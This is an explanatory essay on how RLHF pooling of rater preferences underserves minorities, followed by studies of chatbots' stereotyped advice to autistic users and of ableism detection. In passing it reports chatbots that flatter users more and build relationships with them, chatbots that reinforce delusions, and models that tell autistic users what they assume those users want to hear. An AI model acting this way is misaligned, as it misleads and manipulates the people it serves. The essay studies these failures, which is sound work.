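| Legal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the playful one. This result favors the forty, but it depends on the legal answer being one of the options. Suppose the developers replace the legal answer with a second playful answer that everyone likes slightly less than the first. The first playful answer now wins all its comparisons with the second and 60% of those with the plain one, an average of 80%. The plain answer wins only 40% of its comparisons. The first playful answer therefore gets the highest reward and the forty lose out, although no rater has changed their mind about the two original answers.

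Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the table above, the sixty could pretend to prefer the legal answer to the plain one. If they did, the plain answer's average would fall to 40%, and the sixty's favourite would win with 60%.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grants, so the chatbot leaves them out. That saves most users a little time, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford to go.

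Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling does recover that ranking under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average follow the same bell curve for every option. A scent that most people mildly enjoy but a few can't bear doesn't meet that condition.

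Siththaranjan and colleagues see some benefit in losing information about how strong people's preferences are, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But pooling plays down a strong preference as much when it comes from having migraines as when it comes from malice.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The last step of RLHF can make the imbalance much worse. Xiao and colleagues imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. If developers maximise the reward with no penalty for departing from the starting model, the trained model gives the first answer every time. This happens even if the reward model captures the split perfectly, because the majority's answer still gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it most affects groups underrepresented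 in the data.

In practice developers do use a penalty, and its strength determines how far the collapse goes. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, and suppose that A and B are the only possible answers. The fully trained model's odds of giving A are:

final odds of A to B = starting odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/λ)

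If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the results for the trained model are:

| Strength of penalty (λ) | If 90% of choices favour A | If 66% of choices favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A in 90% of answers | A in 66% of answers |
| 0.5 | A in 98.8% | A in 79% |
| 0.1 | A in all but one answer in 3.5 billion | A in 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set the penalty, λ, between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% when λ is 0.1. That result describes a fully optimised model, but developers often stop training earlier. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the model is still moving towards the same skewed target.

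A stronger penalty creates a different problem by keeping the trained model close to the starting model's bias. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 99% of the time, but 70% of raters prefer B. With λ at 1, the trained model still gives A about 98% of the time. Such lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small language models, the starting model usually assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since each added word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

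Both teams changed the penalty to preserve people's divided preferences. Slocum and colleagues split it into a part that rewards variety and a part that keeps the model near its starting point, so developers can adjust each separately. Xiao and colleagues reward variety by exactly the amount needed to reproduce the reward model's split. Their first version made one small model produce text that hardly resembled English, so they limited the method to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model. The revised version brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did.

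Matching the split among raters does not always improve a model. If 90% of raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine, a chatbot that matches the split would recommend a wrong dose to one patient in ten. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can help when disagreement comes from mistakes. They note that raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and that much of this was probably noise. Their models worked best between standard training and exact matching.

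Even exact matching serves people with migraines poorly. The chatbot would reproduce the reward model's 66 to 34 split and still recommend the scent to two landlords in three. These methods restore the minority's share of the choices, but the reward model has already lost information about how strongly the minority feels.

### How far the outcome can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, which is the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 1 means the model achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it achieves half of that. In the lobby example, suppose each person gets 0 utility from the option they like less. The scent then gives an average of 0.9 units per person and the unscented lobby gives 1.2, so choosing the scent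 has a distortion of 1.33.

Other cases can be much worse. Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let β stand for how reliably people pick what they prefer. They prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

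The proof uses a minority that cares a great deal about one option. Let β be 10, and suppose 316 of every 1,000 people value that option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 684 value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. The minority's option is worth 0.316 on average and each alternative only about 0.068, but a method that sees only the comparisons can do no better than guess which option it is.

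Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a reward. This does not help the ten, because with only two options it would also choose the scent. Nash learning does better than RLHF in the worst cases. Without a penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, twice that of Nash learning. With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially.

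The exponential case arises when developers have people compare some pairs of answers far more often than others, and it shows that pooling can also fail the majority. Suppose β is again 10, and almost everyone values answer C at 1, answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, but one person in a thousand wants only B. C beats both of the others nearly every time, but because of that one person, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If raters compare A and B with C 2,000 times as often as they compare A and B with each other, the reward model will score B above A. If the starting model also hardly ever produces C, and the penalty keeps C rare, training will favour B, although people value A a hundred times as much on average.

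Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases for their proofs. The cases show that even a large number of comparisons doesn't guarantee a good result, but they don't show how much utility today's chatbots lose.

### Recording disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. The spread is narrow when everyone finds the answer fairly good and wide when some people love it and others hate it. Developers can train the model on ordinary anonymous comparisons, without knowing who belongs to which group.

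They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard a rater had used. When they trained it on only one kind of comparison, the text of the answers accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores. When they trained it on both kinds, this fell to 53%, a sign that something hidden was affecting the choices.

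Developers can use the spread to make a system cautious. In the same study, Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread, so an answer did well only if almost nobody would strongly object. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the cautious one 13%. The cautious scoring lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness only from 68% to 66%.

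A landlord's chatbot that gives extra weight to low scores might well leave the lobby unscented. But the spread of scores is estimated from the same comparisons, so it can't restore information that they don't contain. If raters choose A over B 66% of the time, a small difference in average score with a narrow spread fits the data as well as a large difference with a wide spread, and only comparisons with other options can help distinguish the two. This caution also protects anyone who objects, whatever their reason. If 5% of raters hate seeing gay couples in stories, the bottom of the spread will include their scores. But a group that makes up less than 1% of raters may be too small to affect the bottom 1%.

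### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a separate reward model for each group and then adjusted the language model to help whichever group was doing worst. To show why a single reward model is not enough, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. With equal numbers in each group, a reward model trained on their pooled choices predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than tossing a coin, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

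The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Developers still have to choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same person. In the experiment, the method sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but there were only two groups, of equal size and with clearly different tastes.

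On one set of preferences, GPT-4 rated the MaxMin model's answers better than the original model's 57.5% of the time by the larger group's taste and 60% of the time by the smaller group's. For a model trained on pooled comparisons, with ten from the larger group for every one from the smaller, the figures were 55% and 45%. The smaller group gained a lot and the larger one lost nothing, partly because the answers could satisfy both tastes at once. In the lobby, somebody has to lose, and MaxMin would leave it unscented whether that spared the ten or only one person.

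It is also hard to say which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 points to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts for that group. But the added points make the group look better off, which could lead MaxMin to ignore it. MaxMin therefore needs a way to compare scores between groups. Utilitarians face the same problem with individuals.

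MaxMin also has difficulty with small groups, because it must learn their preferences from few examples. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the earlier experiments, in which most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. They found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin served it roughly as well as the majority.

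An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of traits from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how much that group cares about each trait. If a minority makes 100 out of 10,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on those 100 alone typically has about ten times the error of one trained on all 10,000. Learning the traits from everyone reduces that disadvantage.

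Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and on explanations of school mathematics problems. The scores below are averages for the minority group:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
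| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model given the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics. SharedRep came closer to these scores than MaxMin when the minority was small, but MaxMin did better on mathematics once the minority's share reached 15%.

The experiments suited SharedRep because both groups shared some preferences, for short reviews in the first task and correct answers in the second. The method is less promising for a value that few people outside a minority hold. If most people never notice flickering images, the shared traits may not include flicker, and a photosensitive minority would then have no flicker trait to put weight on. SharedRep also assumes that developers know each rater's group, although they could first sort the raters as MaxMin does.

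### Separate models for groups and individuals

Developers can give different groups different answers instead of choosing a single winner. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated sixty raters in three groups of twenty. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons, about 16 each. The researchers used a clustering program to sort the raters and trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

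The separate models predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a pooled model. The gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from about 41% to 69% in one group and from 40% to 73% in another. The third group, which the pooled model had predicted best, rose only from 56% to 64% and became the worst predicted.

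This is good evidence that pooling conflicting tastes makes a reward model less accurate, but weak evidence about small minorities, because all three groups were the same size, even though Gopinadh and colleagues call one of them the majority. The clustering program also used the length of the answers each rater liked, which was a large part of the difference between the groups. Even so, its clusters matched the true groups only moderately well. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

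People also belong to several groups at once. A deaf woman of 75 may share some preferences with other deaf people and others with people her age. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead train one model that takes all of a user's groups into account. It guarantees every named group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees the whole population. Groups whose members agree on a favourite answer can get a nearly perfect result.

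Each person needs to make only one comparison, but the total number of people needed grows as the smallest group shrinks. Suppose there are two possible answers and ten groups, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that no fixed mix of answers would beat the model's by more than 10 percentage points in any group. The formula that Brodkey and colleagues prove then requires about 73,000 people from each group, or about 7.3 million in total if the smallest group is 1% of users. The guarantee covers the worst case, and useful results may take far fewer people. When the researchers simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

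The most individual approach is a separate model for each user. If a user compares the same two options many times, how reliably she prefers one can also show how strongly she feels, but in practice this works only for mild preferences. A person who would lose 12 units from the scent would choose it by accident about once in 163,000 comparisons, so nobody could tell a loss of 12 from a loss of 20 this way. Asking her about options in between, such as a fainter scent or one hour of scent a week, would work better.

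Few people will answer many questions, so developers also use other people's answers to predict what a user prefers. Gârbacea describes systems that represent each user as a point in a space, with similar users close together. Others are trained on many users so they can adapt to a new one from a few examples. This helps people with common tastes, but someone with a rare combination of tastes may have no similar users nearby, so the system's first guesses about her will be based on people unlike her. Adding her stated preferences to the model's input avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone else.

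### A group nobody has labelled

Protecting a group is hardest when developers don't know it exists. The methods differ in how much they need to know beforehand:

| Method | Group labels | Data needed | Effect on an unlabelled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of rewards | None | Anonymous comparisons | Its objections may widen the spread, but nobody learns whose they are |
| MaxMin-RLHF | None, but developers choose the number of groups | Several comparisons from each rater, and about 20% from the minority in one test | It may get its own model or disappear into a larger group |
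| SharedRep-RLHF | Needed, unless developers sort the raters first | Helped most when the minority supplied 1% to 10% | Its data counts towards another group |
| Separate reward modes | None | About 16 comparisons from each rater in the test | It gets its own model only if its choices stand out |
| Groupwise learning | Needed in training and in use | One comparison per person, with a total that rises as the smallest group shrinks | It has no guarantee of its own, only that of a larger group it belongs to |
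| Personal models | None | A history or stated preferences for each user | Each member can get suitable answers once the system has learned enough about them |

Sorting raters automatically works only if they reveal enough about themselves. Gölz and colleagues point out that developers cannot find groups when anonymous users make as few as one comparison each. In the lobby, A wins 66% of the comparisons. It would win the same share if all hundred people mildly liked the scent and nobody got a migraine, so no clustering program could use those results to tell the two cases apart.

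Even with more data, the groups that a program finds may not be the ones that matter. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) studied 1,300 conversations in which people sought emotional support and rated the replies. To describe the data, they put a person in the majority if more than 60% of that person's ratings were high, which left 18.6% of conversations in the minority. The minority gave high ratings to 44% of replies that focused on feelings and 33% of those that focused on facts or advice. The majority rated the two kinds of reply almost equally, giving high ratings to 94% and 91% of them.

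Fu and colleagues then had a program sort people into two groups without that rule. It trained two models and assigned each person to the one that better predicted that person's conversations. This could help a chatbot adapt to people its usual replies don't suit. But people can be dissatisfied for opposite reasons, since one may want more sympathy and another may find it intrusive. A program that allows only two groups could easily put them together.

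Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by asking people how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report numerical utilities instead of choosing between two answers, the standard statistical method of least-squares regression recovers the average utility, even when nobody records who gave which number. In the lobby, ninety reports of +1 and ten of −12 average −0.3, so the system would leave out the scent even without any information about migraines. People would have to report honestly and use the same scale, which is a lot to ask. The developers would also need some raters who get migraines.

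## Whose feedback current models learn from, and how they treat disabled and autistic people

Better ways of combining ratings can't help people who never gave any. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts only 115 raters behind the 169,352 comparisons in HH, a public dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, an average of about 1,470 each. The dataset doesn't show which rater made which choice, so if one of them was autistic, nobody could identify her answers. Researchers have since asked many more people in several countries.

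### Who has been asked

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Participants described how they wanted an AI system to behave, then talked with some of 21 language models about topics of their choice and scored the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These scores record how strongly people feel, which choices between two answers do not.

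Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, which scored 54 on average with a wide spread. The ranking of the models also depended on who did the rating. LLaMA-7B fell seven places when the ranking included only participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven when it included only those from Africa. In the American sample, people who saw the most popular model beside three others made it their first choice only 45% of the time.

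Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, found the group's favourite model and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Compared with the models that representative groups chose, those chosen by all-white groups did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, a harm that the average alone would not show.

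Two years later, 530 of the participants came back to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had trained one on everyone's pooled ratings and another to adapt to each person's own ratings. A third received a description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model. Participants preferred the two trained chatbots, but the personalised one did only slightly better than the pooled one. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes personalisation will help people with minority profiles, but it isn't decisive. Most participants had supplied few ratings to learn from, and a small average gain could hide a large one for people with unusual preferences. Both trained chatbots also flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them.

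The same experiment tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could cheaply replace real participants by simulating each one from their profile. It ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own earlier judgements did, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. A company that simulated disabled users instead of recruiting them could easily miss the differences it wanted to learn about.

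Raters can also choose only from the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick their favourite of four answers to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. If a grieving person would like an answer that draws on her faith, but all four candidate answers are secular, the model can't learn that preference from her choice.

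Taking answers from more models hardly helped, but asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Autistic raters also need varied answers to choose from. If every answer is full of idioms, an autistic woman who takes language literally can't show that she would prefer one without them.

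Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles instead of ratings. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. A program then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

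score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly fair, since a rule that either group rejected would fail. But the score gives little protection to a minority too small to form its own group. Suppose each group has 500 members and 95% of both agree with a rule, for a score of 0.90. If ten autistic people in group A switch from agreeing to objecting and no one else changes their vote, agreement in that group falls to 93% and the score to 0.88, still well above the threshold.

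The researchers recorded or balanced many characteristics of the people they asked, but disability and neurotype are not among those they list:

| Exercise | People | Characteristics recorded or balanced | Autistic participants, if 1–2% were autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country | 15–30 |
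| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Age, gender and ethnicity, in balanced subsets | 36–72 |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | Age, gender, income, region | 10–20 |

If 16% of PRISM's participants had a significant disability, as in the world's population, about 240 disabled people took part. Researchers would need to know which participants were disabled to compare their ratings with everyone else's. Knowing which participants were autistic would not be enough for a reliable comparison, because PRISM probably includes far fewer than 100 autistic people, and Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 produced unreliable rankings of the models.

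The tasks probably kept out most people with intellectual disabilities. PRISM took 70 minutes on average and asked people to write instructions for an AI system in their own words. Raters for Community Alignment had to complete training, pass attention tests and read four answers at a time. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because pilot studies without that filter had produced poor data. The rest had to vote on at least 30 written statements before adding their own. Someone who can show which of two voices they prefer, but can't read a paragraph, could not have contributed.

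### How much the choice of raters changes a model

Leaving disabled people out matters more if their ratings would change what a model does. The closest evidence is about other groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, ethnicity and politics, but the paper does not mention disability.

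They then trained copies of seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal amounts of data. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved toxicity scores by 3.4 percentage points. Training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' improved scores for emotional awareness by 4.7 points. These effects are modest, and a better score may not mean a better response, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the scores. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more than another's.

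How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. So recruiting a few disabled raters isn't enough if a majority vote then discards their ratings.

Collective Constitutional AI provides a cleaner test, but of principles rather than raters. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's rules, and the other used Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models at the time, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's text discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. The public's version told the model to be "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

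The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in BBQ, a test that asks questions about a short text that doesn't contain the answer and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain this. Their experiment can't confirm it, because the two constitutions differed in many other ways, such as the public's stronger emphasis on objectivity. Training a third model on the public's constitution without the sentence about disability would have tested the explanation directly.

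A better score on BBQ also doesn't mean disabled people would like the answers. The sentence may have come from a disabled participant or from someone who wanted to be kind, and the two might disagree about what "understanding" requires.

### Advice to people who say they are autistic

Many autistic people ask chatbots for social advice, and some mention their autism in the hope of a more suitable answer. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how that disclosure affects the advice. They collected 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma for each. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues invite the user out for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to decline and rest or go and get to know the team better.

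Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype. To check that the dilemmas worked, the researchers first added statements such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". The trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The researchers then compared prompts that said the user was autistic with prompts that didn't mention autism. Each model answered every version ten times, for about 345,000 responses in all.

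Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, advised declining social invitations 15.5% of the time without disclosure and 74.4% of the time with it. Wohn and colleagues measure such shifts by dividing the difference by the larger figure, which here gives (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. The shifts were most consistent in four situations:

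| Situation | Advice that became more common | Models with a significant shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social invitation | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| A familiar choice or a new one | Stick with the familiar | 6 of 6 | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| A date | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| A possible confrontation | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

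This measure can make small changes look large, since a rise from 1% to 2% would count as 0.5. But the change in advice about invitations is large by any measure. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation when the user disclosed autism. Disclosure had almost no effect on their advice in dilemmas about intelligence, meanness or honesty.

Models seem to do more than treat "I am autistic" as a statement of a stereotyped trait, such as "I am introverted". If that were all they did, the dilemmas in which stating the trait changed the advice most would also be those in which disclosing autism did. The two effects were strongly correlated in some cases, such as GPT-4o-mini's advice on whether to push for a creative idea (0.77), but each model's average correlation across the stereotypes was low, from 0.01 to 0.33. Wohn and colleagues think some of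 the shift comes from a general tendency to be cautious with autistic users, or to tell them what the model assumes they want to hear.

A model that advises three in four autistic users to decline an invitation does not distinguish those who prefer a quiet evening from those who are too anxious to go.

Wohn and colleagues then showed examples of the advice to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Some found the cautious answers affirming. One said she would rather not be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Others found them infantilizing, and one was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another objected that such advice is "keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." The same person sometimes welcomed caution in one situation and resented it in another.

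Most of the 11 would still tell a chatbot that they are autistic if they wanted advice about relationships. Several thought it better to describe a relevant trait or need than to give only the label, and one suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism. *PRISM-X* found that a much larger and more general group similarly preferred systems that ask people what they want over systems that infer it from demographics or past chats.

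Some participants judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's reasons. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending and was surprised that it focused on the user's comfort. But a model can write a considerate explanation for advice it would give to almost any autistic user, so the explanation doesn't show that the advice was good. Participants who saw charts of how often the advice changed had better evidence of whether the model was doing this than any single explanation could give them.

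The study's dilemmas were artificial, and the models had to choose one of two options, whereas a chatbot could normally ask what the user enjoys or suggest going for half an hour. Newer models have also replaced the six tested, which were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. The figures are good evidence about those six, but researchers would have to repeat the test to know whether the newer models give the same advice.

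### Judging what counts as ableist

Companies also use language models to decide which posts to remove, so it matters whether a model recognises prejudice against autistic people. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models about 2,100 sentences from AUTALIC, a collection of Reddit posts, and asked whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people. They compared the models' labels with those of human annotators, including two autistic graduate students who agreed on the labels for 283 sentences.

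The models relied heavily on individual words. They flagged "aspie" as ableist even when people used it to describe themselves, and often flagged slurs that writers quoted to condemn them. But they usually did not flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after being given 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic. A moderation system built on these models could remove autistic people's conversations with one another and leave up the remarks they object to.

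Part of this pattern may come from the prompt, which asked the models to explain each decision in under five words. Any explanation that short will look like keyword matching. The standard of comparison is also disputable. Many autistic people reject the word "deficit", but some use it to describe their own autism, and two students can't represent them all. Keeping only the sentences on which the two students agreed made the standard more reliable, but also removed the cases most likely to divide autistic people.

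A later study, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), looked closely at 15 sentences that two autistic adults had discussed. In one, somebody asked whether "autism speak" had been good in the past. The autistic annotators recognised this as a reference to the charity Autism Speaks, but a Mistral model misread it as a question about how autistic people talk. In another, the writer told a funny story about a mother who kept denying that her child was autistic, and a DeepSeek model labelled the story ableist. The first model lacked knowledge of the autistic community, and the second failed to recognise affectionate complaint. Fifteen sentences are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

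The same study asked models to rewrite posts in the voice of an autistic or a neurotypical person. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording (0.019 less on a scale from 0 to 1) but preserved the meaning equally well. Some models failed more obviously. When asked for the autistic voice, Mistral NeMo printed only the words "Rewritten Sentence:".

Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training, which they say teaches models to prefer the majority's way of speaking. Their evidence is weak because the models they compared also differed in size, training text and much else. Two of the models were versions that other developers had trained to refuse less, and one of these invented content based on stereotypes instead of rewriting the post. Small models also often fail at unfamiliar writing tasks for reasons unrelated to autism.

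### Replies that sound too neurotypical

Neurodivergent people have written at length online about their experiences with chatbots. For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) collected about 55,000 Reddit posts and comments from communities for people with autism, ADHD, social anxiety or dyslexia. The posts and comments were written between November 2022 and January 2024, and the researchers read and coded 1,653 of them. People used chatbots to organise tasks, learn without feeling judged and work out what neurotypical people meant. Some complained that ChatGPT's answers were too neurotypical and didn't account for how they think. Others had trouble with long blocks of text.

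Many of these users rewrote their prompts until the answers suited them, and shared what worked. This suggests that the model could often give better answers but didn't by default. Users who most need a different style therefore have to do extra work to get it, and those who find writing hard may not manage. The posts can't show how common the complaint is, because satisfied users have less reason to post and people who don't use Reddit are left out.

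*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits in 3,984 posts by people who said they were autistic. It also found that someone who has ChatGPT rewrite every message to sound neurotypical is masking automatically and may lose their own voice. Some posts described chatbots reinforcing delusions. If a system's success were measured by how often people used it, automatic masking would count as a benefit, even for a user who later regretted it.

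*ATTUNE*, by Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues, describes a system that tries to change the defaults by giving each user a profile with seven settings, including how literal the language should be, how much formatting to use and how far to avoid commands. The model is also instructed not to recommend masking, such as making eye contact. Across 40 test answers, phrases associated with masking fell from five without the system to none with it. The same instructions also produced none without special training, so a company could probably get that benefit by changing its prompt.

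The results are weak evidence of whether autistic people would prefer the answers. The team did not design the system together with autistic people, and software did all the scoring. The team used keyword rules to guess the training profiles from Reddit posts, and only half the guesses were right in a sample it checked. The average helpfulness score fell from 4.29 to 3.29 out of 5. Muniganti and colleagues argue that the scoring favours long answers, which can overwhelm some users. But in one of their examples, a user with low tolerance for visual clutter asked about rights at work and got two short sentences, though such a user may still want to know all their rights.

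### Finding the cause

A biased answer can come from a model's initial training text, later feedback, or the wording of the prompt. A model may advise an autistic user to stay at home because much of what people have written about autism describes social difficulty, because raters rewarded cautious answers, or because the prompt included nothing about the user except "I am autistic". The remedy depends on the cause. Changing the raters would do little if the problem lies mainly in the prompt, and a better prompt might not be enough if training has taught the model to associate autism with danger.

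None of these research teams trained otherwise identical models, one on autistic people's ratings and one on non-autistic people's. Wohn and colleagues changed only what the user disclosed, which shows that disclosure altered the advice but not how the models came to respond that way. Huang and colleagues changed only the constitution. Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings a model learned from, but they compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants.

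Such an experiment would begin with an open model whose developer has also released the version from before feedback training. It would then have four steps:

1. Measure how much disclosing autism changes the advice of that early version.
2. Train several copies of it on the same questions and candidate answers, using ratings from autistic people for some copies and from non-autistic people for others. Repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.
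3. Give every copy real questions from autistic users in three forms: with no mention of autism, with "I am autistic", and with a specific need, such as "I like parties but loud music hurts".
4. Have autistic people judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and ask those who followed the advice some weeks later whether they were glad they had.

Suppose that every copy advises 15% of users who don't mention autism to decline an invitation. When users do mention it, the early version advises 40% to decline, the copies trained by non-autistic raters 75%, and those trained by autistic raters 45%. The original text would then account for a 25-percentage-point shift, feedback from non-autistic raters would add 35 points, and feedback from autistic raters would add 5. If the shift nearly disappeared whenever users described a specific need, asking them one question about their needs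 might help more than retraining the model.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. If 1–2% of people are autistic, researchers would have to screen 15,000 to 30,000 members of the public to find 300 autistic raters. Recruiting through autistic organisations and online groups could be faster, but their members may be unusually confident with written language. To include people with intellectual disabilities, the researchers could read the answers aloud, use pictures and offer two choices at a time. They should also record when a supporter helped, since the choice might then be partly the supporter's.
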